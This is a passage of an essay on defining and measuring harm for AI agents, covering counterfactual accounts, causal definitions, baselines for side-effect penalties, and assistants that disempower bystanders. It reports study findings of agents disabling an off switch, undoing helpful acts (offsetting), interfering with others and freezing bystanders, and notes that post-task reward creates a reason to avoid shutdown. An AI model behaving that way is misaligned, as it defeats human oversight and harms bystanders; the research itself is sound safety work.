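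The counterfactual account is popular partly because the obvious alternatives do worse. If harming someone means putting her in a state that is bad in itself, painless killing is harmless, since being dead isn't painful. If it means leaving her worse off than before, preventing her recovery from an illness is harmless. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, describe a mother who drugs her son while he is recovering from a long illness, so that he stays as ill as he was. She has clearly harmed him, though he is no worse off than before. The counterfactual account gives the right answer in both cases. It also gives harm a size, which any measure of effects on others needs.

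The philosopher Ben Bradley listed the account's virtues in "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), but rejected both it and its rivals. He concluded that moral philosophers should stop using the concept of harm.

### When something else would have done the damage

In one of Bradley's cases, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another can produce the same effect.

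Hanna, following Justin Klocksiem, replies that an event, such as invasive surgery that saves a life, can be harmful in some respect without being harmful overall. The heart attack hurt Batman and killed him, but overall it deprived him of only a moment of life. Bradley admits that this is somewhat plausible. If Batman knew that either the heart attack or the other cause of death was about to kill him, and that both were equally painful, he would have little reason to care which it was.

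This means that neither the heart attack nor the cannonball counts as the cause of Batman's lost years, since removing either one alone would not have saved him. Neil Feit answers that several events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone, which he calls plural harm. Batman would have lived if neither event had happened. *Plural harm: plural problems* (*Plural harm* for short) gives reasons to doubt that this can satisfactorily solve the problem. One difficulty is deciding which events belong in the group.

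Feit also uses plural harm in *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits* (2022) to answer the objection that a harmful act may leave someone better off than a beneficial one. For example, an act that leaves someone with a well-being of 5 harms her if she would otherwise have had 6, while an act that leaves her with 3 benefits her if she would otherwise have had 1.

The account's verdict on preemption is harder to accept when the agent himself would otherwise have done something worse. In a case from Alastair Norcross, a sports coach loses his temper and chokes a philosopher. Without his anger-management classes, the coach would have dismembered the philosopher. The account implies that the choking benefited the philosopher. Bradley objects that people could then make their violence beneficial just by becoming more dangerous.

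Hanna accepts the verdict if the coach had no better way to control himself. If he acted freely, Hanna compares the choking with a world in which he doesn't try to hurt the philosopher. More generally, Hanna holds that a free act harms someone if she would have been better off had the agent not freely performed an act of that type, where the agent's intentions determine the type. But the coach also intended to restrain himself, and the philosopher would have been worse off without any restraint. Hanna therefore uses the coach's more fundamental intention, which was to hurt. This gives the right answer for the coach, but it makes harm depend on a ranking of intentions, which may be hard to find in a machine.

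Other philosophers have changed the comparison in different ways:

- Daniel Immerman compares an act with the agent's doing nothing, which makes the choking harmful. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* objects that this fails when an agent does several things at once. If a thief whistles while he steals, for instance, the whistling seems to count as harmful, because there would have been no theft if he had done nothing.
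- Norcross lets the context of a conversation pick the alternative, and concludes that harm gives us no distinctive reasons for action. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him.
- *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes giving priority to the alternatives that bear on the practical question a situation raises.

Adam Wingårdh objects in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that even in most ordinary cases, it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off. If he is right, most of the cases the counterfactual account was meant to explain don't count as harm under it. Dawid and Senn raised a similar doubt about patients whose recovery depends partly on chance.

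### Keeping the golf clubs

Batman buys a set of golf clubs for his friend Robin, but then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

Hanna accepts that Batman may have harmed Robin slightly. In Bradley's version, the Joker talks Batman out of the gift. Preventing a benefit can be harmful, as when someone steals medicine on its way to a patient. If the Joker harms Robin, he does so only by changing Batman's mind, so the change of mind must harm Robin too. Hanna adds that the account doesn't turn every gift not given into a harm. If Batman decides against giving Robin his car, the closest world without that decision may be one where the idea never occurs to him, and Robin doesn't get the car there either.

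This is a good argument if we only want to measure the effect on Robin, who has no clubs no matter who is responsible. It is less convincing if the measure is meant to guide behaviour, because changing one's mind about giving Robin a present would count the same as destroying one that Robin already owned.

Johansson and Risberg give a more difficult example. Batman gives Robin a very good set of clubs, but would otherwise have given him an even better set. On the counterfactual account, the gift harms Robin. They propose instead that an event harms someone if it adversely affects her wellbeing, and they don't analyse "adversely affects" any further. Their proposal fits our intuitions about these cases, but a designer would have to decide what counts as an adverse effect before using it to calculate harm.

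### People who would not otherwise have existed

Derek Parfit, who accepted a version of the counterfactual account, also described one of its most difficult problems, which he called the non-identity problem. A fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now, although she can give it only a poor start in life. If she waited several years, she would have a different child, and the child she has now would never have existed. Her decision therefore doesn't make this child worse off if its life is worth living, so the account implies that she hasn't harmed the child.

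Seana Shiffrin rejects the comparison and holds that a condition can be a harm in itself, so an act can harm a child even if the child is glad to be alive. Gardner (2014) argues that this non-comparative view is inadequate, but that harm can still explain what is wrong in such cases. One such explanation compares states instead of acts. The girl's decision causes her child to have a poor start, and if the child existed without that poor start, it would be better off. But nearly everyone suffers some illness or injury, so by this reasoning almost every conception harms somebody. A defender has to add that the benefits of life usually outweigh these harms.

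Expected return and empowerment have the same problem, because both require a value for the person in each course of events. If a designer assigns a return of 0 to a child who never exists, then creating any child with a positive expected return counts as an improvement, however badly the child's life starts.

### Actual causes and default utilities

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) argues that preemption is a problem about causation, and that theories of causation already have a solution. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an example of preemption: Suzy breaks a bottle by throwing a rock, but if she hadn't thrown hers, Billy would have thrown his and broken it. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, which shows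 that Suzy caused the breakage.

In the definition that Beckers and colleagues use, an action $x$, rather than an alternative $x'$, causes an outcome $o$, rather than $o'$, if three conditions hold:

- Both $x$ and $o$ actually happen.
- If we hold some set of other variables at their actual values (the set may be empty) and replace $x$ with $x'$, the result is $o'$, which is incompatible with $o$.
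- No smaller part of $x$ would do by itself.

To define harm, they give each outcome a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 and choose a default utility $d$, which may depend on the context. The action $x$ harms someone if, for some $x'$ and $o'$, it causes $o$ rather than $o'$ in this sense and

$$u(o) < d \qquad\text{and}\qquad u(o) < u(o')$$

The harm is strict if $x'$ would not in fact have led to anything worse than $o$.

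For the heart attack, let $H$ be the heart attack, $C$ the cannonball's arrival, $S$ death from the heart attack, $K$ death from the cannonball, and $D$ Batman's death. Each is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The equations are

$$S = H, \qquad K = C \wedge \neg S, \qquad D = S \vee K$$

The second equation says that the cannonball kills Batman only if his heart hasn't already stopped.

| Course of events | $H$ | $K$ | $D$ |
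|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No heart attack | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No heart attack, with $K$ held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is no harm under the counterfactual account, which compares the first two rows. Beckers and colleagues can also use the third row, so on their account the heart attack is a cause of death. If being alive has utility 1 and is the default, and being dead has utility 0, both inequalities hold, so the heart attack harmed Batman. It is also strict harm, because the cannonball would have left him no worse off than the heart attack did.

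Batman's decision to keep the golf clubs causes Robin to be without them, and Robin would prefer to have them. But if the default is having no clubs, Robin's utility isn't below the default, so he isn't harmed. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default could be receiving them, and Batman would then harm him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues treat tips similarly. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are a large part of a waiter's income, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

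The definition also covers the case where two people shoot someone at the same instant and either shot would have killed him. Removing one shot while holding the other fixed wouldn't save him, so neither shot is a cause by itself, but the two together are. This is close to Feit's plural harm, and the third condition on causes limits which events belong in the group.

Another example concerns a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car. Its passenger, Bob, suffers an injury with a utility of 0.5. Hitting the stationary car would have given him 0, and no injury would have given him 1. If we hold fixed the fact that the car doesn't hit the stationary one and remove the crash into the fence, Bob is unhurt. The car therefore harmed him, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, since he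 could have steered to safety. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The definition shows that the manufacturer and Bob disagree about whether alerting him was a real option, but it doesn't settle that question.

### Degrees of harm and chance

In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues define the degree of harm relative to an alternative as

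$$\max\big(0,\; \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\big)$$

and take the largest value over the alternatives that pass the causal test. The car harms Bob by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The default limits how much a lost benefit can count. If Robin has a utility of 0.5 without the clubs and 0.6 with them, and the default is 0.5, the degree of harm is zero.

When the outcome is uncertain, a designer could average this figure over the possible outcomes. Beckers and colleagues argue that it isn't always appropriate to weight each person's harm by its probability and add up the results, and they consider other ways of weighting chances. For example, a designer might give a one-in-a-million risk of a harm less than a millionth of the weight the same harm would get if it were certain to happen. They also allow the default to be a range instead of a single number, which seems useful when it's unclear exactly what a person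 should have been able to expect.

### Choosing which effects to follow

Richens and colleagues agree that the difficult cases for harm are also difficult cases for actual causation. They still compare an action with a default action, but allow the comparison to cover only some of the paths by which the action affects a person. For example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Her theft affects Bob directly, by taking the clubs, and indirectly, by leaving Eve nothing to steal. If we count both paths, Bob is no worse off. To measure only the direct harm, we compare the theft with a case in which Alice doesn't steal the clubs and Eve still behaves as she actually did, stealing nothing. Bob keeps his clubs in that case, so Alice's theft harmed him by whatever they were worth.

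Whether failing to benefit someone counts as harm depends on the default action. If Alice has no obligation to give Bob any golf clubs, the default is that she doesn't, so keeping them does him no harm. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him.

Which causal paths to count isn't always obvious. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, and this prevents Eve from stealing $2. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues count only the direct path for the theft, which makes it harmful, and all the paths for the shooting, which makes it harmless. They treat the shooting differently because Alice fired to prevent the torture.

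Beckers and colleagues object that whoever builds the model can tailor the result by choosing the paths. Richens and colleagues reply that a question about harm is incomplete until someone specifies the comparison, just as a question about a drug's effect is incomplete without a control treatment. This reply is reasonable when a person is asking the question, but a robot that has to calculate harm before acting would need a rule for choosing the paths, and Richens and colleagues don't provide one.

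### Where the two approaches disagree

Richens and colleagues argue that an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The second sharpshooter kills him. The officer couldn't have saved him, so counting all causal paths gives no harm. But the soldier survives if we have the officer attempt the rescue while holding fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. With survival as the default, Beckers and colleagues' definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him.

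The two definitions disagree in the opposite direction when someone steals money from Bob and a friend then replaces it. If the default is what Bob had at the start, he ends up with no less than the default, so the theft doesn't harm him under Beckers and colleagues' definition. Richens and colleagues can exclude the causal path through the friend's gift and count the full amount stolen as direct harm.

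Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample in which a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the harm relative to the default is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, so anyone asking whether the drug hurt this patient should compare it with giving no drug.

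The difference also affects Treatments 1 and 2, for which Richens and colleagues calculated expected harms of 0 and 0.1, while *Quantifying Harm* gives 0.16 and 0.20. Of the 20 patients in every hundred who die after Treatment 1, 16 would have survived with Treatment 2, so *Quantifying Harm* counts them as harmed by Treatment 1. After Treatment 2, the allergy kills all 20 patients who die, including 4 whom the disease would have killed whatever the doctor did. Treatment 1 is less harmful on both definitions, but Richens and colleagues' figure of 0 for it seems closer to what a patient means when she asks whether a drug is harmful, since she probably isn't asking whether another drug would have worked better for her.

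### A second robot in the corridor

Preemption also affects the other criteria. Suppose the robot closes Ann's door A, but a caretaker would have closed it a minute later, before she chose. Her expected return is the same as if the robot had done nothing, because she gets 5 from room B either way. Her empowerment, log₂ 3 (1.58 bits), and her goal-attainment power are also the same. If nobody had closed the door, her expected return would have been 6 and her empowerment 2 bits.

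The losses-only reward from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compares the result with the initial state, so it counts a loss of 1 when the robot closes the door. But it counts the same loss if the robot leaves the door open and the caretaker closes it before the robot finishes, so the robot still has no reason to leave it open. Penalizing only the losses that the robot causes would give it a reason, because it would lose 1 for closing the door and nothing if the caretaker closed it.

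Ann gains nothing from this restraint, since the caretaker closes the door anyway. Ignoring preempted damage therefore seems reasonable for a single robot. This changes if the caretaker is a second robot with the same reward, and each robot has some small reason of its own to close the door. If each counts only the difference its own action makes, and expects the other to close the door, neither counts any loss to Ann from closing it first. If each instead counts the losses it causes, and the penalty is larger than its gain from closing the door, both leave it open and Ann gets her 6.

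## Compared with what: the choice of baseline

Every criterion so far compares Ann's position with some other position, so each has difficulty with the caretaker who was about to close her door anyway. A robot needs a baseline if its designer wants to say that an action made Ann worse off, or to count losses more than gains. It can do without one if it only maximises her expected return or her empowerment, because subtracting the same number from every action's score does not change how the actions rank.

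Researchers have picked different baselines. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use the initial state, and Richens and colleagues use a default action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that an AI system's behaviour sets limits on how much harm it can expect its decisions to cause. This harm is also relative to a baseline decision that someone has to specify.

### The caretaker closes three doors

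Suppose the caretaker is now about to close B, C and D instead of A, before Ann chooses. The robot can let him, stop him, or funnel Ann by closing the same three doors and raising the worth of A to 10. Suppose also that Ann rents rooms A and B, so her landlord owes her two working doors, which give her 1 bit of empowerment. The table shows the change in her empowerment, in bits, relative to each of four baselines.

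| Robot's action | Starting state | Robot does nothing | Robot picks one of the three at random | Two doors, as her lease requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | −2 | 0 | −0.67 | −1 |
| Funnel | −2 | 0 | −0.67 | −1 |
| Stop the caretaker | 0 | +2 | +1.33 | +1 |

The funnel costs Ann 2 bits compared with the starting state and nothing compared with what would have happened. The difference between those two figures is the caretaker's contribution. If $E$ is her empowerment, $s'$ the actual result, $s_0$ the starting state and $s^{\varnothing}$ the result if the robot does nothing, then

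$$E(s') - E(s_0) = \big[E(s') - E(s^{\varnothing})\big] + \big[E(s^{\varnothing}) - E(s_0)\big]$$

For the funnel, this is −2 = 0 + (−2).

The order of the actions is the same in every column, but it depends on the baseline if the designer penalises any change in Ann's empowerment, up or down. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot loses 2 for leaving the caretaker alone and nothing for stopping him. If the baseline is inaction, the penalties are swapped, so stopping him goes from the best action to the worst.

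### The starting state

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a simulated environment for testing side effects, points out that using the starting state as the baseline requires no computation. That state may also be a good one, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use this to explain why penalising large changes can be a rough proxy for what people want.

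The starting state works badly as a baseline when anything other than the robot is changing the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in their sushi restaurant environment, where the robot could reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it took the diner's dish off the belt. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and taking the dish as 0. A robot with no penalty scored 0.8. Adding a relative reachability penalty measured from the starting state lowered the score to 0, because the penalty, which was meant to prevent side effects, led the robot to take the dish.

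Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. It is also called clinginess, because the robot clings to the world as it found it. In a restaurant, this deprives someone of a meal. A much more capable machine would have a reason to guard against everyone's future actions, since any of them might cause a change that reduces its reward.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives a formal test. Remove the reward for the robot's task, so that only the added reward $r_{\text{aux}}$ remains, and calculate the value of a policy $\pi$ from the start:

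$$W_{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right]$$

The robot has an incentive to interfere if some policy scores higher than a baseline policy such as doing nothing. In the corridor, a robot that loses a point for each bit Ann loses compared with the starting state scores −2 for doing nothing and 0 for stopping the caretaker, so it has an incentive to interfere.

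But the test assumes that doing nothing is the right default. If the caretaker is closing the doors because the floors behind them are rotten, stopping him is meddling. If he is locking a tenant out of a room she has paid for, stopping him may be what a decent neighbour would do, even though Ann loses the same 2 bits in both cases.

### The world without the robot

If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, the measure no longer attributes the effects of the caretaker's and the diner's actions to the robot. In one version of this baseline, nobody ever switches the robot on. In the other, the robot is present but does nothing, though it can still affect people by blocking a corridor, for example. The first version also depends on what the robot's owner would have done instead, which might well have been to buy another robot.

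This baseline gave nearly ideal results in the sushi test, but it failed in another, where a robot earned 50 points for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell off and broke. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted. An intact vase therefore counted as a departure from the baseline, and the robot kept losing reward for it after collecting the 50 points. Its best plan was to put the vase back on the belt and let it break. A robot with a discounted relative reachability penalty did this and scored 0, while one with no penalty scored 0.98.

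This is called offsetting, and it can leave people worse off than if the robot had never helped. Suppose a robot opens a fifth room for Ann and she moves her piano into it. To match a world without it, the robot would have to close the room again, with the piano inside. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, notes that this baseline requires an agent to reverse its actions as far as possible, regardless of any harm this may do.

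The baseline can also affect whether a machine lets people turn it off. Krakovna and colleagues tested a robot that could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the starting state as the baseline, the robot did not disable the switch under any of the penalties. With inaction as the baseline, it disabled the switch under the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties that counted only losses. Disabling the switch lets the robot do more than it could if it did nothing, and a penalty for losses does not count that gain.

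Small disturbances cause a different problem. If the robot delays Ann by a second in the corridor, she may meet a different person, and a year later her life may look quite different. Almost any action then counts as having a large effect. Lindner and colleagues explain that a large penalty makes the robot do nothing at all, while a small one may also allow real damage. *SafeLife 1.0* runs the simulation many times with the robot acting and many times without, then compares the two distributions of states instead of two single states, so differences due to chance tend to average out.

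Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the world without the agent to separate good performance from bad. They object to the usual practice of comparing an agent with the best possible one, because an agent can fall short of the best and still do good. Since breaking a vase is bad but not a catastrophe, they add a second reference point, the value $V^{\perp}$ of a simple course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. If $V^{\varnothing}$ is the value without the agent, performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ when

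$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}$$

In their grid-world example, $V^{\perp}$ is 0 and $V^{\varnothing}$ is about 7.8. Of that, 4.1 comes from the state people had already reached when the agent arrived and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. An agent that froze the world on arrival would therefore score 4.1. It would have taken nothing away from the starting state, but it would have moved people 47 per cent of the way from the world without the agent to catastrophe.

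### Doing nothing at this step

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tried to prevent offsetting by restarting the comparison at every step. Their baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have followed if the robot had behaved as it did until now and then done nothing. Each change adds to the penalty once, when the robot makes it. After the robot lifts the vase off the belt, the safe vase becomes part of the baseline, so putting it back would not reduce the penalty. The table shows what Krakovna and colleagues' robots did with a discounted relative reachability penalty.

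| Test | Starting state | Robot never acts | Robot does nothing at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the diner's dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Vase | Saves the vase | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Saves the vase |
| Box | Pushes the box aside | Pushes the box aside | Pushes the box aside |

In its simplest form, the stepwise inaction baseline doesn't penalise a robot for delayed effects. Suppose the robot drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is still whole, so the penalty is small. When the vase lands, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing at that step, so the baseline includes the breakage and the robot isn't penalised for it.

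Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is to simulate the future from both states, with the robot doing nothing in each, and to compare the values

$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V(s_{t+k})$$

Suppose a whole vase is worth 1 at each step, a broken one is worth 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the vase stays whole forever, its value is 1. If it breaks after two steps, its value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The robot therefore loses 0.81 as soon as it lets go.

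This doesn't help when a robot should clean up after itself. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts the breakage when the robot opens the door, so the robot is penalized then. Once the robot is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the baseline now includes the broken vase, and the robot gains nothing by closing the door to save it. Comparing with a world in which the robot never acted would give it a reason to close the door.

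So a good baseline would let the robot undo some effects but not others. Lindner and colleagues suggest it should undo what it did only as a means to its task, such as opening the door, and keep the result the task was meant to achieve, such as the vase being safe. One proposal is to return to the never-acted baseline and reward the robot for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the robot ignore other damage, and that many tasks have no clear finishing point. They add that a robot that earns reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

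Delayed effects can also depend on other people's choices. Suppose a robot moves a vase within reach of someone who then decides to break it. If the designer counts the breakage against the robot, the robot has a reason to control what people do near vases, but otherwise it can do damage without penalty by getting a person to do it.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a robot driving along a winding road stops acting, it will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the robot's actions are compared with doing nothing, it would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but it is specific to driving, and a robot surgeon would need a different one.

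### Random behaviour and other reference policies

Yang and colleagues compare an assistant with one that acts at random. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be a bystander's effective empowerment, summed over time, when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. The loss is $J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the random policy. A random assistant has no goals and favours nobody, and a designer can simulate one even where "doing nothing" has no clear meaning.

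However, the result depends on which actions are on the list. With the robot's four original actions and no caretaker, leaving Ann alone counts as a loss of 0.75 for her. If the robot gains a fifth action that locks every door and leaves her with nothing, the random average falls from 6.75 to 5.4. Leaving her alone then counts as a gain of 0.6, although its outcome is the same as before. Random behaviour is also a very low standard for skilled work. A random driver would crash almost at once, so any driver who stayed on the road would count as greatly benefiting the passengers.

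The reference can also be another sensible action, as when Li and colleagues compare one treatment with another. This suits a doctor who must prescribe one of two drugs.

### Accepted practice

In medicine, the obvious baseline is often the standard of care. Suppose, as Richens and colleagues do, that the guidelines require a doctor to give Treatment 1, and she gives nothing. Of every 100 patients, 50 die, and 30 of those would have lived with the treatment, so the expected harm compared with the standard of care is 0.3. If a passer-by with no duty to the patients also gives them nothing, the same patients die, but the harm is 0 because the baseline is no treatment.

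Accepted practice is useful as a baseline because people can look it up before they act. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to price the side effects of AI agents, goes further and writes the default into a contract. For each action, the contract names a safe alternative that serves the same purpose while committing the outside world to as little as possible. Operators can't change the default after seeing the price, so they can't pick one that makes the agent look harmless.

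This baseline's weakness is that accepted practice may itself be bad. If caretakers in Ann's building have always locked tenants out at noon, the closed doors count as no loss to her. Similarly, comparing a hospital's doctors with its guidelines can't show whether the guidelines themselves harm patients.

### A level that others owe the person

Another possible baseline is a level of wellbeing that others owe a person, as with the default utility of Beckers and colleagues. Using it doesn't require simulating what the robot might have done, and it protects Ann equally no matter who reduces her options.

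Richens and colleagues object that no single level works for every case. Someone who wins a lottery and loses half the money to a thief is still rich, so the theft would count as harm only if the level rose with the winnings. In another of their examples, Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs and decides not to. She doesn't know that Eve is planning to rob him and would be afraid to if he were holding a club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, Bob's level must be higher than his wellbeing after being robbed. But he would have stayed above that level if Alice had given him the clubs, so by the same test Alice has harmed him too.

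The level specifies what Bob should have, but not who should provide it. Ann's lease, for example, entitles her to two doors, but her landlord is the one who owes them to her. The robot scores one bit below the level if it leaves the caretaker alone. That is fair if the landlord employs the robot to keep the doors open, but rather harsh if it only came to deliver a parcel.

### Leaving someone in the vat

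If doing nothing is the baseline, leaving a trapped person where she is counts as having no effect on her. In one layout of Tong and colleagues' game, a vat with a person in it stood on the robot's shortest route. A robot trained only to reach its goal smashed the vat to get there faster, incidentally rescuing the person 98.7 per cent of the time. Adding a penalty for damage, measured against stepwise inaction, reduced the rescue rate to 0.3 per cent. Adding the empathy term raised it to 99.8 per cent.

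Both terms use the same baseline, but the penalty counts only losses, while the empathy term also rewards improvements. A designer can therefore get a robot to rescue people without treating a failure to rescue as harm. But the robot will then weigh the rescue against its other rewards, like any other good deed, which would be unacceptable in a lifeguard, who has a duty to rescue people.

Under a different baseline, the omission counts as a loss. Yang and colleagues describe an assistant that disempowers a bystander by omission when it leaves them trapped in a corner, since the bystander has more control when the assistant acts at random. But people usually blame someone for an omission because that person had a duty to act. Bob can complain if a shop clerk keeps the golf clubs he has paid for, but not if a stranger fails to give him some.

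Designers of AI systems have to take a position on this. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance for Anthropic's model Claude, which tells Claude never to assume that an unhelpful answer is safe. The guidance also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions, and treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that other people do with its help. It counts the downsides of refusing, but doesn't hold Claude responsible for everything it fails to prevent.

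### Norms or causes

None of these baselines is neutral. The starting state favours whoever is well placed now, and using inaction means assuming that the robot has no duties. A random policy depends on someone's list of actions, and accepted practice includes whatever is wrong with it. Researchers also want the baseline to serve different purposes. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* uses it to filter out events that the robot didn't cause, so it needn't be safe or sensible. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, and no single baseline can serve both purposes for the car on the winding road.

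Someone who thinks causal structure can supply the baseline can say that at least the first job is factual. Once we have defined what it means for the robot to do nothing, we can use a good enough model to work out whether Ann's doors would have closed in that case. That seems right, and it is enough if we only want to know how much difference the robot made.

A causal model alone doesn't seem to be enough to identify harm. In Richens and colleagues' golf clubs example, Bob has the clubs if and only if Alice hands them over, and the equation is the same whether she is a friend or a clerk he has paid. Keeping the clubs is a harm in the clerk's case only because her default action is to hand them over, and the equation doesn't specify that default.

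A defender of the causal view can reply that the model should include the payment. It would then show that clerks nearly always hand over goods after a customer has paid, while friends rarely give away golf clubs. The default would be whatever usually happens in the circumstances, and a machine could learn this from data without being told about anyone's rights.

The two views disagree when what usually happens differs from what people are entitled to. Suppose the clerks in a shop nearly always keep the goods that customers have paid for. If the default is what usually happens, Bob loses nothing when his clerk does the same, which is hard to believe. Or suppose a friend has given Bob new clubs every year without promising to, and this year she doesn't. By the same rule, she harms him. That is less absurd, since Bob may have come to rely on the gift, but many people would say she has only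 stopped being generous. If people's considered judgements matched what usually happens in both cases, a machine could probably learn the baseline by observation. The shop example suggests that they don't, and that somebody has to tell the robot what Ann's lease says and whether enforcing it is part of the robot's job.

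## Effects on several people at once

Helping Ann may leave somebody else worse off. Suppose Ben lives across the corridor from her, each of them has four doors, and a trolley blocks two of Ann's. The robot can push the trolley into an alcove or across the corridor, where it will block two of Ben's doors. Either way, Ann's empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2. A robot that maximises only her empowerment has no reason to prefer the alcove, and if the alcove is one step farther away, the robot will leave the trolley in front of Ben's doors.

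### A blocked hallway

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the first version of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, shows this effect in simulation. A machine assistant shares a small grid with a bystander and the user it is trying to help. Each person has to touch a key and then reach a star. Both can stand on the star at once, so neither has to fail for the other to succeed.

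In one grid, the user starts in a corner behind some boxes. The assistant lets the user out by pushing a box to the right, which blocks a hallway that the bystander needs. The user would have done just as well if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box. The assistant could pull the box back afterwards but never does, presumably because this wouldn't increase the user's empowerment.

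Yang and colleagues trained assistants on four different objectives: the user's empowerment, the spread of positions that Du and colleagues used as a substitute for it, the number of states the user could reach, and the unpredictability of the state the user ended up in. The bystander lost empowerment under all four, so counting a user's options instead of measuring control doesn't avoid the problem. An assistant that could only push boxes was less useful to the user than one that could also pull them, but it reduced the bystander's empowerment by a similar amount.

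In another grid, the assistant had no body, but it could move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps. It froze the bystander more and more often as training went on, although its objective didn't mention the bystander. People in these grids can't walk through each other, so a bystander who moves about can get in the user's way.

In the revised version, an assistant that knew the user's goal and tried to help the user reach it froze the bystander more than an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment. This is probably because the first assistant had a particular route to keep clear and gained whenever it stopped the bystander from stepping into it. A frozen bystander also occupies a square for four steps, which hardly matters to an assistant that knows the user is going elsewhere but matters more to one that treats every nearby square as a place the user might want to reach.

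### How often bystanders lose control

To find out how common the effect is, Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts of a five-by-five grid for each condition. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less effective empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. This happened in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on the condition.

These rates include every shortfall, however small, so they do not show how much control the bystander lost. They are also affected by chance, because Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment from simulated random moves. Even if an assistant had no real effect on the bystander, the bystander's estimated empowerment would be lower than with a random assistant about half the time. With 100 layouts, chance alone would nearly always give a rate between 40 and 60 per cent. A rate of 96 per cent is therefore strong evidence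 that the assistant reduces the bystander's control, but a rate near 50 per cent is no evidence of this. A rate of 27 per cent suggests that the bystander was usually at least as well off as with a random assistant.

The estimate also covers only a short period. It measures how much a person's next move reveals about where they will be three moves later, if everyone moves at random in the meantime. A box that blocks a hallway six squares away does not change the bystander's estimate until the bystander gets closer.

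The layouts make disempowerment more likely. The program that generates them puts the user in a spot with few exits, places boxes around the user, and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the user starts with a lot to gain from the assistant and the bystander starts with a lot to lose. Yang and colleagues say the effect can occur even if the user doesn't start out trapped, but that it requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. The rates therefore show what can happen in cramped places, and they might be quite different in a typical home or hospital.

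The rates also include omissions. Leaving a bystander stuck in a corner counts the same as blocking their hallway, because a random assistant would sometimes let them out by accident.

### Adding the bystander's empowerment

The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the corridor example, this sum is 4 bits if the robot uses the alcove and 3 bits if it blocks Ben's doors, so the robot takes the extra step to the alcove.

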